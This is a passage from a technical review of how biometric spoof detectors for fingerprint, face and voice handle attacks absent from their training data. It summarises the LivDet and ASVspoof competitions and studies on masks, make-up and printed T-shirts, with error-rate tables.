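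For each fusion rule, they simulated fakes of every quality and plotted the range of resulting error rates. The error rates for the new fakes almost always fell inside this range, which they took as evidence that the method can predict the effect of unseen attacks. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the range runs from fakes no better than the impostor's own trait to perfect replicas, so the error rate for nearly any fake would fall inside it. The range gives a designer only very wide limits on the possible damage.

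Their comparison of fusion rules is more informative. They trained two new rules on simulated fakes as good as those in the strongest known groups, assuming that half of all impostors present no fake, a quarter a fake fingerprint and a quarter a fake face. They set every rule to reject 2% of genuine users. The table shows how often each rule accepted impostors, averaged over 25 runs. The last two columns give the overall acceptance rate for the assumed mixture of impostors, first with the new real fakes and then with strong simulated ones.

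| Fusion rule | Real fake fingerprints | Real fake faces | All impostors, real fakes | All impostors, simulated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two scores | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Extended likelihood ratio (perfect replicas) | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Likelihood ratio with uniform attacks | 47.4% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 25.3% |
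| Likelihood ratio with simulated fakes | 31.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| Support vector machine with simulated fakes | 17.9% | 19.1% | 9.3% | 14.0% |

Both older protective rules accepted more of the real fakes than the ordinary likelihood ratio, which makes no allowance for attacks. The 2% limit on rejected genuine users may explain this. A rule that puts less trust in a high score also gives many genuine users a lower total, so the designer has to lower the threshold to let them in, as in the example of the woman in bad light.

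Training on fakes based on measurements worked better than training on perfect or uniform ones. The likelihood ratio rule trained this way accepted 8.8% of impostors overall, against 10.2% for the ordinary likelihood ratio rule. But multiplying the two scores, which requires no model of attackers, gave the lowest overall rate with real fakes, 7.1%. Rates varied so much from run to run that the differences between the best rules may mean little.

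The support vector machine was much better than the other rules against simulated fakes, but it was not the best against real ones. Its designers had trained it on the same kind of simulated fakes that they used in the simulated test. Like cross-validation on collected data, training and testing on one's own simulation measures performance only on attacks the designer already had in mind. Most of the support vector machine's disadvantage came from fake faces. It accepted 19.1% of them, though this figure was especially unstable.

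### Attacks that nobody thought to simulate

Designers can simulate the effect of an attack without knowing how anyone would carry it out, which weakens the objection that proactive design covers only attacks somebody has imagined. For example, the input to a fusion rule is just two matching scores. A fake made from an untried material will produce some pair of scores, and a designer can test all the possible pairs. Similarly, a word filter uses only which words are present. Putting the whole text into a picture has the same effect on the filter as disguising every word, so a simulation that allowed enough changes would include image spam even if its designer had never thought of pictures.

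But the designer still has to judge which effects an attacker can achieve easily. Dalvi and colleagues counted each added word as one unit of effort, and Biggio and colleagues limited the number of words changed. Both choices are reasonable if spammers edit messages word by word. A spammer who puts the text in a picture removes every suspicious word at once, though the file is larger. A filter with evenly spread weights would make word-by-word editing harder but would not protect against pictures.

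Designers also cannot solve the problem by allowing for every possible effect, since an attacker who could change all the features freely would defeat any classifier that relies on them. A designer who assumes too strong an attacker will turn away genuine users or choose a worse rule, as the results for the extended likelihood ratio suggest.

A simulated attack is therefore better at revealing a weakness than at showing that a system is secure. If a filter fails when a simulated spammer changes ten words, the designer has found a real problem, provided that actual spammers could find those words. If the filter passes, the test shows only that it withstands attackers with the knowledge and costs the designer assumed. Dalvi and colleagues thought adversaries were so resourceful and unpredictable that people would always have to intervene regularly, and they hoped only to make that work easier.

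## Fingerprint spoof detectors and materials they were not trained on, 2009 to 2025

Instead of relying on simulated attacks, a designer can make artificial fingers and train on them, usually to build a spoof detector. The detector works alongside the matcher and decides whether a finger is real or fake. Its training data contain attacks, but laboratories make their fakes from a handful of materials and an attacker can choose another. Spam filters have the same form of mismatch, but spammers wrote their messages to get past earlier filters, while laboratories usually just try to make a good copy of a finger.

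### What a spoof detector measures

Some detectors use extra hardware to measure pulse, temperature or even odour, but most research concerns software that analyses the image the sensor already takes. *Evaluation of Liveness or Anti-spoofing in Biometric Systems*, by Schuckers, Adler and colleagues, lists several signs such software can look for. Sweat spreads from the pores of a live finger along its ridges, so two images taken a few seconds apart differ in a characteristic way. Skin also stretches differently from artificial materials when it presses on glass. Other methods need only one image and check, for example, whether the surface is coarser than skin or the ridges are too even in brightness. Since about 2015, most designers have instead let neural networks learn the features from labelled images.

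Schuckers and colleagues distinguish features that only a live finger has, such as a heartbeat, from features that merely differ between live fingers and known fakes. Nobody knows how the second kind will differ for a material that was not in the training set. A detector that has learned to reject coarse surfaces because its training fakes were coarse may accept a smoother fake.

### The LivDet competitions and the standard error rates

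Until 2009, each research group tested its detector on its own small collection of fakes. The University of Cagliari in Italy and Clarkson University in the United States then started the International Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet), which takes place every two years. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) describes the first seven editions. Entrants received labelled images of real and fake fingers, trained their detectors and submitted the programs. The organisers ran the programs on images entrants had not seen. In a parallel competition for complete devices, the organisers told entrants about some of the fakes in advance but not others.

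LivDet now reports its results in the terms of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the international standard for testing spoof detectors. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector takes for real. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real traits that it takes for fake. For fakes of type s,

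APCER_s = (fakes of type s classified as real) / (all fakes of type s presented)

The standard defines APCER for one type of fake at a time because an average over types depends on how many of each the laboratory happened to make. Suppose a detector accepts 1% of one type and 40% of another. A test with 900 fakes of the first type and 100 of the second gives an average of 4.9%, but a test with equal numbers gives 20.5%. An attacker who knows which type works can use only that one, and the detector would then accept 40% of the fakes, well above either average.

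Results from LivDet's device competition show the same problem. In 2015, one device accepted 6.29% of all fakes but 28% of those made of Play-Doh. In 2017, the best device accepted 1.62% of all fakes but 10% of Play-Doh fakes. Reporting results separately for each material reveals these weaknesses, but only for materials the laboratory tested.

### Early tests with new materials

Yambay, Schuckers and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of environmental conditions and novel spoofing methods*, trained detectors for three fingerprint readers on a baseline collection. They then recorded real fingers in heat, cold and high humidity, and made fakes from three latex-based materials that were not in the baseline. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies the same share of real and fake fingers.

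| Reader | Baseline data | New data, not in training | After retraining on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identix | 3.5% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| Crossmatch | 5.9% | 55.6% | 9.6% |
| Digital Persona | 5.8% | 36.6% | 11.4% |

On the Crossmatch reader, the detector performed worse than chance. These figures do not separate the effect of new materials from that of the weather, which changes real fingers. But Yambay and colleagues found that the new fakes got past the detectors in almost all cases.

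Marasco and Sansone (2011), in *On the Robustness of Fingerprint Liveness Detection Algorithms Against New Materials*, tested five published detection methods on LivDet 2009 images from two readers, with fakes made of gelatin, silicone and Play-Doh. In one experiment they trained each method on all three materials. In the other they left one material out of training and tested on it, which is known as a leave-one-attack-out test. Four of the five methods did worse in the second experiment. The average of the error rates for live and fake fingerprints rose from 31% to 39% for a method that measured only coarseness, from 29% to about 38% for one based on sweat, and from 12.5% to 15.7% for the most accurate method, Marasco and Sansone's own, which combined several kinds of feature. The fifth method improved slightly, from 39% to 36%.

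These increases are much smaller than those of 2010, partly because most of the methods already performed poorly on familiar materials. Marasco and Sansone also describe their training sets inconsistently, and in one place seem to say that a set contained only one material. The comparison is better evidence for their general conclusion that published accuracies were too optimistic than for any particular figure.

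Rattani, Scheirer and Ross responded in 2015 by treating spoof detection as an open-set problem, in which a classifier may meet classes absent from its training data. An ordinary two-class detector labels every image "real" or "fake", even one unlike anything it has seen. Rattani and colleagues used a support vector machine and calibrated its scores with extreme value statistics, so that it gives little confidence to either label when an image is far from the training examples. *Fingerprint Spoof Generalization* (Chugh and Jain, 2019) reports that its equal error rate on LivDet 2011 data was 19.7%, still far too high for practical use.

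### How LivDet tested unseen materials

The first three LivDet editions used much the same materials. Micheletto and colleagues suspected that entrants had begun to tune their detectors to those materials. The organisers therefore put some unfamiliar materials into the 2015 test set, and from 2017 they used entirely different materials for training and testing. The table shows the average results of the three best detectors in each edition.

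| Edition | Materials in the test set | Real fingers rejected (BPCER) | Fakes accepted (APCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Known | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| 2011 | Known | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| 2013 | Known | 6.3% | 21.6% |
| 2015 | Some new | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 2017 | All new | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | All new | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 2021 | All new | 1.1% | 27.0% |

Errors fell between 2013 and 2019 although the tests became harder. Neural networks probably account for much of the drop, since the 2015 winner used one and they were the most common kind of entry by 2019. But some of the materials left out of the training set were not entirely new to entrants. The 2017 test fakes were made of gelatin, latex and a liquid form of Ecoflex, a silicone rubber. The training set contained ordinary Ecoflex, and gelatin and latex had appeared in earlier editions, so experienced entrants had already worked with them.

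The 2021 result has two likely causes. Half of the test data came from a new technique called ScreenSpoof, which copies a fingerprint from traces left on a phone screen, while all the training fakes were casts made with the finger owner's cooperation. But the three best detectors also accepted 17% of the test casts made this way. Micheletto and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which for the first time contained nothing resembling glue. The two glue-like materials in the test were the hardest to detect, and one of them had been much easier to detect in 2019, when the training set included wood glue.

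A fake fingerprint's material does not fully determine how hard the fake is to detect. The 2017 and 2019 editions used the same training materials, and both tested liquid Ecoflex. Detectors recognised it very easily in 2017 but only about as well as other materials in 2019. An inexperienced person had made some of the 2017 fakes, and some volunteers appeared in both the training and the test data that year. Both factors make detection easier. A skilled attacker can therefore make a fake that is new to a detector from a material the detector was trained on.

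### Adapting a detector to a new material

The most direct repair is to add the new fakes to the training set, which removed most of the increase in error in Yambay and colleagues' experiment. But somebody first has to notice that attackers are using a new material. People who receive spam can report it, while a biometric system treats a successful fake finger as an ordinary login. Chugh and Jain think many attacks probably go undetected. Rattani and colleagues proposed using their open-set detector to flag fakes made of unfamiliar materials and then updating the detector with them, though this works only for fakes unusual enough to be flagged.

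A designer may also have only a few fakes made from the new material. *Universal Material Translator* (Gajawada, Popli and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that applies the texture of those fakes to images of real fingers to produce many more training examples. Chugh and Jain report that a detector trained this way caught 78% of fakes while rejecting 0.1% of real fingers. The method still requires some fakes made from the material that attackers are using.

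### Synthesising materials from known ones

Chugh and Jain extended this idea to materials the designer has no examples of. Their Universal Material Generator blends the textures of two known materials, in the hope that an unknown material will resemble one of these blends.

The program begins with small patches of two fake fingerprints, x and y, made of different materials. A neural network turns each patch into a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where particular visual patterns occur. For each map, the program replaces the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the first patch with those of the second:

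t = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

This keeps the layout of the ridges in x but gives them the texture statistics of y. If a map has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in x, and an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 in y, then a value of 12 in x becomes 4 × (12 − 10) / 2 + 16 = 20. The program then takes the midpoint between the original and converted values, here 16. A second network converts the maps back into an image.

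Chugh and Jain added synthetic images of real fingers to the training data, as well as synthetic images of fakes. Otherwise the detector could have learned to recognise traces of the synthesis instead of the properties of fakes, much as Martins da Cruz and Cormack's spam filter learned to recognise new messages by their dates.

Chugh and Jain tested the method with Fingerprint Spoof Buster, a neural network that had seemed close to solving the problem. Chugh, Cao and Jain (2017) had reported in *Fingerprint Spoof Buster* that it averaged 99.03% accuracy on LivDet 2015. The new test used 4,912 images of fakes in twelve materials and 5,743 images of real fingers. Chugh and Jain trained twelve versions of the detector, leaving out a different material each time, and set the threshold to reject 0.2% of real fingers. The table shows the share of fakes detected for the four hardest materials and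 for all twelve together.

| Material left out of training | Trained on real fakes only | Synthetic images added |
|---|---|---|
| Gelatin | 55.0% | 98.0% |
| Printed paper | 55.4% | 80.2% |
| Play-Doh | 58.4% | 72.4% |
| Silicone | 67.6% | 98.6% |
| All twelve, weighted by number of images | 75.2% | 91.8% |

The share of missed fakes fell from about 25% to 8%. Among these four materials, blending helped least with Play-Doh, and the detector still missed more than a quarter of the Play-Doh fakes. This may be because Play-Doh lies outside the range that blends of the other materials cover.

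The test was easier than an attack with a wholly new material would be, because the detector always trained on the eleven other materials, and some were closely related. The twelve included two kinds of latex, so the detector had trained on one when it was tested on the other. The threshold also depended on very few images, since 0.2% of the 1,000 images of real fingers in the test is only two.

The improvement was smaller on the LivDet 2017 data, which had only three training materials. Spoof detection rose from 73% to 81% with 1% of real fingers rejected, and overall accuracy rose from 95.4% to 95.9%.

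Chugh and Jain also made eight fakes from a physical mixture of silicone and latex paint, with three images of each. A detector trained on the two materials separately caught every fake made of either one, but only 20 of the 24 images of the mixture (83%). Adding synthetic blends of the two to the training data raised this to 23 (96%). This was the most favourable case for the method, because the designers knew which two materials to blend.

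### Detectors trained only on real fingers

A one-class detector does not need examples of fakes, because it learns what legitimate samples look like and rejects whatever differs too much from them. A two-class detector in effect compares how common an image x is among real and fake fingers, and accepts it if

p(x | real) / p(x | fake) ≥ t

A new material makes the denominator, p(x | fake), wrong. A one-class detector leaves it out and accepts x if p(x | real) ≥ t. This in effect assumes that fakes are equally likely to produce any image. Biggio, Fumera and Roli made the same assumption about matching scores in their fusion rule.

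Engelsma and Jain (2019), in *Generalizing Fingerprint Spoof Detector*, built such a detector from generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained together. One network, the generator, produces artificial images of real fingers, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from genuine images. As the generator's images become more realistic, the discriminator has to rely on finer details of real skin. After training, they discarded the generators and used the discriminators as spoof detectors, averaging their scores with the score from another kind of network.

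They divided twelve materials into two groups of six. They trained an ordinary two-class neural network on one group and tested it on the other, then swapped the groups. They trained the one-class detector on 8,330 images of real fingers and ran the same tests on it. With 0.2% of real fingers rejected, the one-class detector caught 49.8% of fakes on average, compared with 40.3% for the two-class network. It did better on seven of the twelve materials.

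The largest difference was on Play-Doh, where the one-class detector caught 96.3% of fakes and the two-class network caught 6.0%. Some of these fakes were bright green. The two-class network had learned a boundary between real fingers and six other materials, and green clay happened to fall on the real side. Both detectors had trouble with clear materials because the camera captures the attacker's skin through them. A fake that produces a normal-looking image will get past any one-class detector, even if the material is new.

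Engelsma and Jain did use about 120 images of fakes in each experiment to decide when to stop training. These came from the six materials not used in that test, so the test materials remained unseen, but the method still needed a few examples of attacks.

The main disadvantage of one-class detectors is that they can also reject unusual real fingers. Suppose a hypothetical detector measures only moisture, and the real fingers in its training set average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If it rejects anything below 20 or above 80, it will reject about 0.3% of similar fingers. If cold weather dries real fingers and lowers their average to 35, it will reject about 7% of them. It will reject a fake that measures 90, whatever the material, but accept one that measures 45. Widening the limits would let in more of the dry fingers, but also more fakes.

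A two-class detector can also wrongly reject unfamiliar real fingers, as Yambay and colleagues' weather tests suggest, but it may still accept a dry real finger if none of its training fakes looked dry. Engelsma and Jain reduced the risk by recording 585 people at three sites, and they tested on a site absent from the training data. They report detection rates with the threshold set to reject 0.2% of real fingers, so their results do not show whether a threshold chosen at one site would still reject only 0.2% at another.

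### The 2023 and 2025 competitions

*LivDet in Action* (2019) introduced a more realistic test, in which entrants to the software competition also had to combine their spoof detector with a fingerprint matcher. *LivDet2023* (2023) kept this test and added new datasets. To discourage detectors adapted to the benchmark, the organisers stopped supplying training data for the 2025 edition. Entrants chose and declared their own, as Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues report in *LivDet2025* (2025).

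Only three detectors for ordinary contact readers took part. The table shows their results on two readers, separately for casts made with the owner's cooperation and for ScreenSpoof copies.

| Detector | Reader | Real fingers rejected | Cooperative casts accepted | ScreenSpoof copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | Dermalog | 13.3% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| UNIFESP | GreenBit | 2.2% | 15.4% | 28.1% |
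| Derm C | Dermalog | 1.8% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| Derm C | GreenBit | 0.9% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| jiiov | Dermalog | 0.9% | 7.1% | 46.2% |
| jiiov | GreenBit | 1.8% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

(Derm C accepted 96% of all fakes in another part of the same competition, so its figures may not be reliable.)

All three detectors accepted more ScreenSpoof copies than cooperative casts. Differences in material cannot explain all of this gap, because there was also a gap when both were made of latex. Among the GreenBit images that the organisers selected for a later test, jiiov accepted 8% of the latex casts and 58% of the latex ScreenSpoof copies.

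More recent training data did not clearly help. UNIFESP trained only on LivDet data from 2009 to 2017, which predates ScreenSpoof, while jiiov also used the 2021 and 2023 collections, synthetic images and its company's own data. On the GreenBit reader, where the two rejected similar shares of real fingers, UNIFESP accepted far fewer ScreenSpoof copies than jiiov did but more than twice as many cooperative casts.

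A matcher stops some fakes that the spoof detector misses. With its matcher, jiiov accepted about 5% of the cooperative casts and between 26% and 30% of the ScreenSpoof copies. It also rejected 19% of genuine attempts.

The competition for contactless photographs of fingers had a single entry. It rejected at most 1.4% of real fingers on each of three phones whose models were in its training data, but 93% on a fourth phone that was not represented there. Two-class detectors can therefore also fail badly on legitimate samples when the equipment changes.

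### Whether the gap has narrowed

The best detectors have become much better at recognising unfamiliar materials in conventional casts. By 2019 they made far fewer errors on materials missing from the training set than the best detectors of 2009 had made on known ones. How far the gap between known and unknown materials has closed is less clear, because LivDet has not tested the same detectors on both since 2017. Researchers who have measured the gap, such as Chugh and Jain, found that it was still large at a strict threshold and that training on synthetic materials removed much of it but not all.

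New ways of making fakes have been a more persistent problem than new materials. ScreenSpoof caused high error rates in 2021 and again in 2025, four years after entrants could first have learned of it. Orrù and colleagues conclude that the problem of generalising to new attacks "remains unresolved".

All of these tests used fakes that were unfamiliar to the detector, which is different from using fakes designed to defeat it. The LivDet organisers chose materials that copied fingers well and were practical to work with, and they do not describe adapting any physical fake to an entrant's detector. Their results are therefore closer to an old spam filter's results on new spam than to the results of Lowd and Meek's attackers, who studied one filter closely.

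In a partial exception, the organisers of the 2025 edition trained their own neural network on LivDet 2015 images, assuming that the entrants also used neural networks, though they did not know the details. They made small changes to images of fakes until their network classified them as real, then tested the three detectors on the altered images. For one ScreenSpoof material, the share that jiiov accepted rose from 31% to 78%, while the share that UNIFESP accepted fell from 27% to 1%. Derm C rejected many of the altered images because it could not extract features from them. Orrù and colleagues describe these attacks as relatively naive and expect that better ones could do considerably more damage. Because they altered image files rather than artificial fingers, the experiment does not show whether the changes would survive being made into an object and pressed on a sensor.

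## New attacks on face, iris and voice authentication, 2015 to 2026

Attackers can produce new voices and faces more easily than new fingerprints. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) notes that current software needs only a few seconds of recorded speech to imitate a voice, and that listeners can no longer tell the best imitations from real recordings. Researchers who run benchmarks for voice, face and iris detectors have therefore tested them on attacks that differ from those in the training data, as the LivDet organisers did for fingerprints.

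### ASVspoof and synthesis methods missing from training

The ASVspoof challenges (ASV stands for automatic speaker verification) started in 2015. Entrants build detectors that separate real speech from speech produced by text-to-speech software or by voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. The 2019 edition was the first to include voices made by neural networks. In 2021 the organisers supplied no matched training data, because nobody can predict what future synthetic speech will be like. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports that results on synthetic speech were still close to those of earlier editions, but that attacks recorded in real rooms were hard to detect.

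The fifth edition drew 53 teams, and its full evaluation appeared in April 2026. The table shows the data for its main task, detecting spoofed speech.

| Part of the data | Speakers | Real recordings | Spoofed recordings | Kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

No speaker or attack occurs in more than one part of the dataset. All eight training attacks are text-to-speech systems, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), so the training set contains no voice conversion.

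Seven of the sixteen evaluation attacks are adversarial: their makers altered synthetic speech to mislead the spoof detector, the speaker matcher or both. Wang (2026) describes how contributors also tuned their attacks, to varying degrees, against surrogate detectors, which stand in for systems that the attacker cannot examine. These attacks are closer to deliberate evasion than anything in the fingerprint competitions before 2025, although nobody tuned them against the entrants' own detectors.

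Entrants could compete in a closed condition, training only on the challenge's own data, or in an open condition, where they could start from a model pretrained on other speech. That speech could not include any speakers or utterances from the evaluation set. One large public speech collection was not allowed because some of its speakers are also in the evaluation set.

The organisers scored each detector by a cost:

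cost = 1.9 × (share of real speech rejected) + (share of spoofed speech accepted)

A detector that rejects 5% of real speech and accepts 10% of spoofed speech has a cost of 0.095 + 0.10 = 0.195. The main ranking used each detector's lowest cost across all thresholds.

### What the fifth edition found

Wang and colleagues compared eight attacks in detail. In the closed condition, the hardest to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins pieces of recorded speech, perhaps because the training set contained no system of this kind. The two easiest were recent voice-cloning systems. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was a cloning system called YourTTS, with a cost of 0.33.

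Pretrained models made every class of attack easier to detect and narrowed the differences in difficulty between classes, but adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect than the others. In the closed condition, one adversarial filter made a cloned voice much harder to detect.

A second task tested complete verification systems, which had to reject both ordinary impostors and synthetic voices, as Chingovska and colleagues had urged in 2014. Each system's score was 1.58 times the share of genuine users rejected, plus 0.16 times the share of ordinary impostors accepted, plus 0.84 times the share of spoofs accepted, so lower scores were better. The best score was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one.

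Besides using new attacks, the organisers compressed some of the real and spoofed speech, but only in the evaluation set. Encodec, a neural network that compresses speech and rebuilds it, caused the most errors, and the second-best closed entry had a cost of 0.55 on speech processed with it. Real speech processed this way is partly the product of a neural network, so a detector may reject it as spoofed. The overall scores therefore combine the effects of unfamiliar attacks, speakers and compression.

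The ranking also left out the problem of choosing a threshold. In use, a designer has to choose one before seeing any attacks. The organisers calculated a second cost at a threshold fixed in advance, −ln 1.9 ≈ −0.64, which suits scores that are logarithms of likelihood ratios. The open-condition entry with the lowest cost in the main ranking produced scores between 0 and 1, all above −0.64, so at the fixed threshold it would have accepted every recording, for a cost of 1.0. Wang and colleagues found that converting each score y to ln(y / (1 − y)) largely solved the problem. A score of 0.1 becomes −2.2, which is below the threshold, so the recording is rejected.

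Errors on these recordings have since fallen further. An academic leaderboard quoted in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) lists four commercial detectors with equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79%. But the challenge's rules on training data did not apply to these detectors, so some may have trained on speech from the same synthesis systems. New conditions are still a problem. In the *RADAR Challenge 2026*, which tested detectors on multilingual speech altered by compression, noise and echoes, some detectors that did well during development did less well on the blind test.

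### Leaving out one kind of face attack at a time

Early face detectors looked for blinking and head movement, which a printed photograph lacks. Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues (2019) recount in *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* that these detectors failed completely against videos and against photographs with the eyes cut out. Later detectors learned to recognise the surface texture of prints and screens but were less effective against masks.

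Earlier public collections of face attacks covered either photographs and videos or masks, so Liu and colleagues assembled SiW-M, which contains thirteen kinds of attack: printed photographs, videos on a screen, five kinds of mask, three kinds of make-up and three coverings for part of the face. This allowed leave-one-attack-out tests on a much wider range of face attacks than before.

Their own detector grouped the known fakes by similarity and learned to separate each group from real faces. It then assigned each new sample to the most similar group. This approach suits a new attack that shares a visible trait with an old one, such as a mask made of a different material.

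Liu and colleagues distinguished between attacks that designers know about but have no data for and attacks that designers do not know about. A leave-one-attack-out test reproduces only the first situation, because the researcher knows the full list of attacks while choosing the features and settings and can keep whichever design does best across the list.

SiW-Mv2, a later version, has fourteen kinds of attack. In *CPG-PAD*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to test a detector built on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. They first passed small patches of real and fake faces through CLIP and looked for recurring patterns in its internal features. Some of these "visual concepts" were easy to interpret, such as fold lines in paper or holes cut for the eyes. They then trained the detector to locate these patterns while it learned to separate real faces from fakes.

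The table gives the average of the two error rates for the five left-out attacks on which a plain CLIP detector did worst. The last column shows how many real faces CPG-PAD rejects if its threshold lets through only 1% of the fakes.

| Attack left out of training | Plain CLIP, average error | CPG-PAD, average error | CPG-PAD, real faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up that hides identity | 14.79% | 0.77% | 1.53% |
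| "Funny eye" covering | 10.64% | 4.45% | 57.47% |
| Cosmetic make-up | 8.19% | 4.19% | 22.61% |
| Transparent mask | 2.77% | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| Video on a screen | 2.62% | 2.62% | 6.90% |
| All fourteen attacks | 3.03% | 1.02% | 6.65% |

About half of the improvement in the average comes from one attack, make-up that hides identity. Both detectors had errors below 0.4% on eight of the fourteen attacks, so there was little to improve on those. The average is low despite poor performance on the eye covering, where stopping 99% of the fakes would mean turning away more than half of genuine users.

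Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds for the average errors using the test scores, and they acknowledge that this may make the errors look too low. In a separate experiment on four other datasets, they also set thresholds on validation data, and CPG-PAD's average error rose only from 2.08% to 2.28%. They do not report the same check for the left-out attacks, where a suitable threshold may be harder to guess.

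### Why large pretrained models help

A detector trained only on printed photographs and screens may learn to recognise the edge of a sheet of paper but not the way light passes through a plastic mask, because no training example made that useful. A large pretrained model has already learned to represent many materials, textures and shapes from other images, so the designer needs the known attacks mainly to train the detector on which of these features matter. The detector may still misclassify a new attack, but it is more likely to have the features that would reveal the attack.

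In *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*, Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026) looked for such features directly by passing iris images through SigLIP, a general model of images and text not trained to detect spoofs. Several kinds of attack formed partly separate clusters, although others overlapped. The experiment used only 224 images, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any level of accuracy.

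In the face tests on SiW-Mv2, the dataset's original detector had an average error of 9.40% on attacks left out of training, compared with 3.03% for plain CLIP. CLIP's advantage was smaller when Zhang and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, with average errors of 6.52% for the best older method and 5.43% for plain CLIP.

Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which attacks were absent from a model's training data. Images collected from the web may well include people in masks and heavy make-up. The ASVspoof organisers could exclude pretrained models whose data overlapped with their evaluation set, but a face attack left out of the spoof-detection data may still have appeared in the pretraining images.

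### Nylon masks and printed T-shirts

Testing detectors on an attack that appeared after they were designed avoids some of these difficulties, because the designers could not have adjusted their methods to it. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (November 2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues tested stretchable masks printed with another person's face. They used a phone to record 28 masks and the real faces of 100 people, then ran five published detectors without retraining them. Each detector had four versions, trained on different sets of three public datasets, and the table gives their average equal error rates.

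| Detector | Mask worn over the face | Mask worn on the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% |
| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% |

The best detectors performed well on an attack that was not in their training data. However, pretraining does not guarantee better performance on a new attack. FLIP, which is based on a pretrained model of images and text, did worse than CF and DGUA on masks worn over the face, and its error rose to about 15% when mannequins wore the masks.

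The errors reflect more than the novelty of the mask, because the phone, the rooms and the people were also new to the detectors. Manasa and colleagues did not record a familiar attack, such as a printed photograph, in the same conditions for comparison. GACD's error varied widely between its four versions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for masks worn over the face, so its average depended heavily on the choice of training data.

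The figures for the back of the head are also hard to interpret because an assistant recorded these attacks with the phone's rear camera, while genuine users recorded themselves with the front camera. The difference in image quality could have helped a detector separate the two groups, or it could have made the detector less accurate. The recordings of masks worn over the face are easier to interpret because people made them with the front camera, in the same way as the genuine recordings.

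In April 2026, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues described attacks with faces printed on T-shirts in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*. They used 1,608 recordings of 100 shirts and 152 recordings of genuine users, all made with the same camera. In a 2023 study of the same shirts, face recognition systems accepted about 99% of the attacks when they compared the shirt with the same image of the target that was printed on it. The best of the five detection methods tested in that study, which combined several detectors, had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. Ibsen and colleagues consider this comparable to how current detectors generally perform on unknown kinds of attack.

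Most face detectors receive only a cropped picture of the face, which removes the clearest sign of this attack. Ibsen and colleagues instead locate both the face and the person in the full image and measure the vertical distance from the top of the person to the top of the face. This distance is small for a real face and much larger for a face on a shirt. The check separated the shirts from the genuine users perfectly. As with the spam filters that Zdziarski described, the weakness was in how the system prepared its input, and retraining on cropped faces could not have restored the missing information.

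Ibsen and colleagues designed the check for this attack and tested it on the same collection of shirts, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would detect other attacks. A nylon mask worn over the face would pass, because the face is where it should be. The researchers suggest running the check alongside an ordinary detector. The shirts were new to the detectors, but border authorities had already identified them as a possible means of attack. The shirts therefore belong to Liu and colleagues' first category, attacks that designers know about but have no data for.

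### A change of scene with the same kind of mask

An experiment from October 2026 suggests how much error a change of setting alone can cause. In *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026) recorded four silicone masks and the real faces of 50 people with a camera built into a pair of glasses. Some recordings show people sitting in a car, and others show them walking towards the camera indoors or outdoors. The attack was a silicone mask in every setting, though each test used a mask that was not in the training data.

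| Training scene | Test scene | Masks accepted | Real faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 0.23% | 0% |
| Walking | Walking | 5.16% | 24.71% |
| Car | Walking | 20.52% | 1.99% |
| Walking | Car | 0.04% | 38.37% |

These results are for the researchers' own method, which they designed to ignore differences between scenes. When they trained two earlier detectors in the car and tested them on people walking, the share of masks accepted rose from 1.44% to 53.72% for one and from 0.44% to 33.51% for the other.

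The walking scene is harder even for a detector trained on it, so the fairest comparison is between the two rows tested on walking people. Training in the car instead raised the share of masks accepted from about 5% to 21%. It also lowered the share of real faces rejected, which suggests that the threshold chosen in the car was too lenient for walking people. The detector trained on walking people and tested in the car accepted almost no masks but rejected more than a third of real faces.

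The estimates are very uncertain because they come from only four masks and three runs. The 95% confidence interval for 20.52% runs from about 7% to 46%, and the one for 5.16% runs from 0% to 100%. Even so, if the walking recordings had contained a new kind of mask, a reader could easily have blamed the entire rise on the mask.

### Irises with one attack left out

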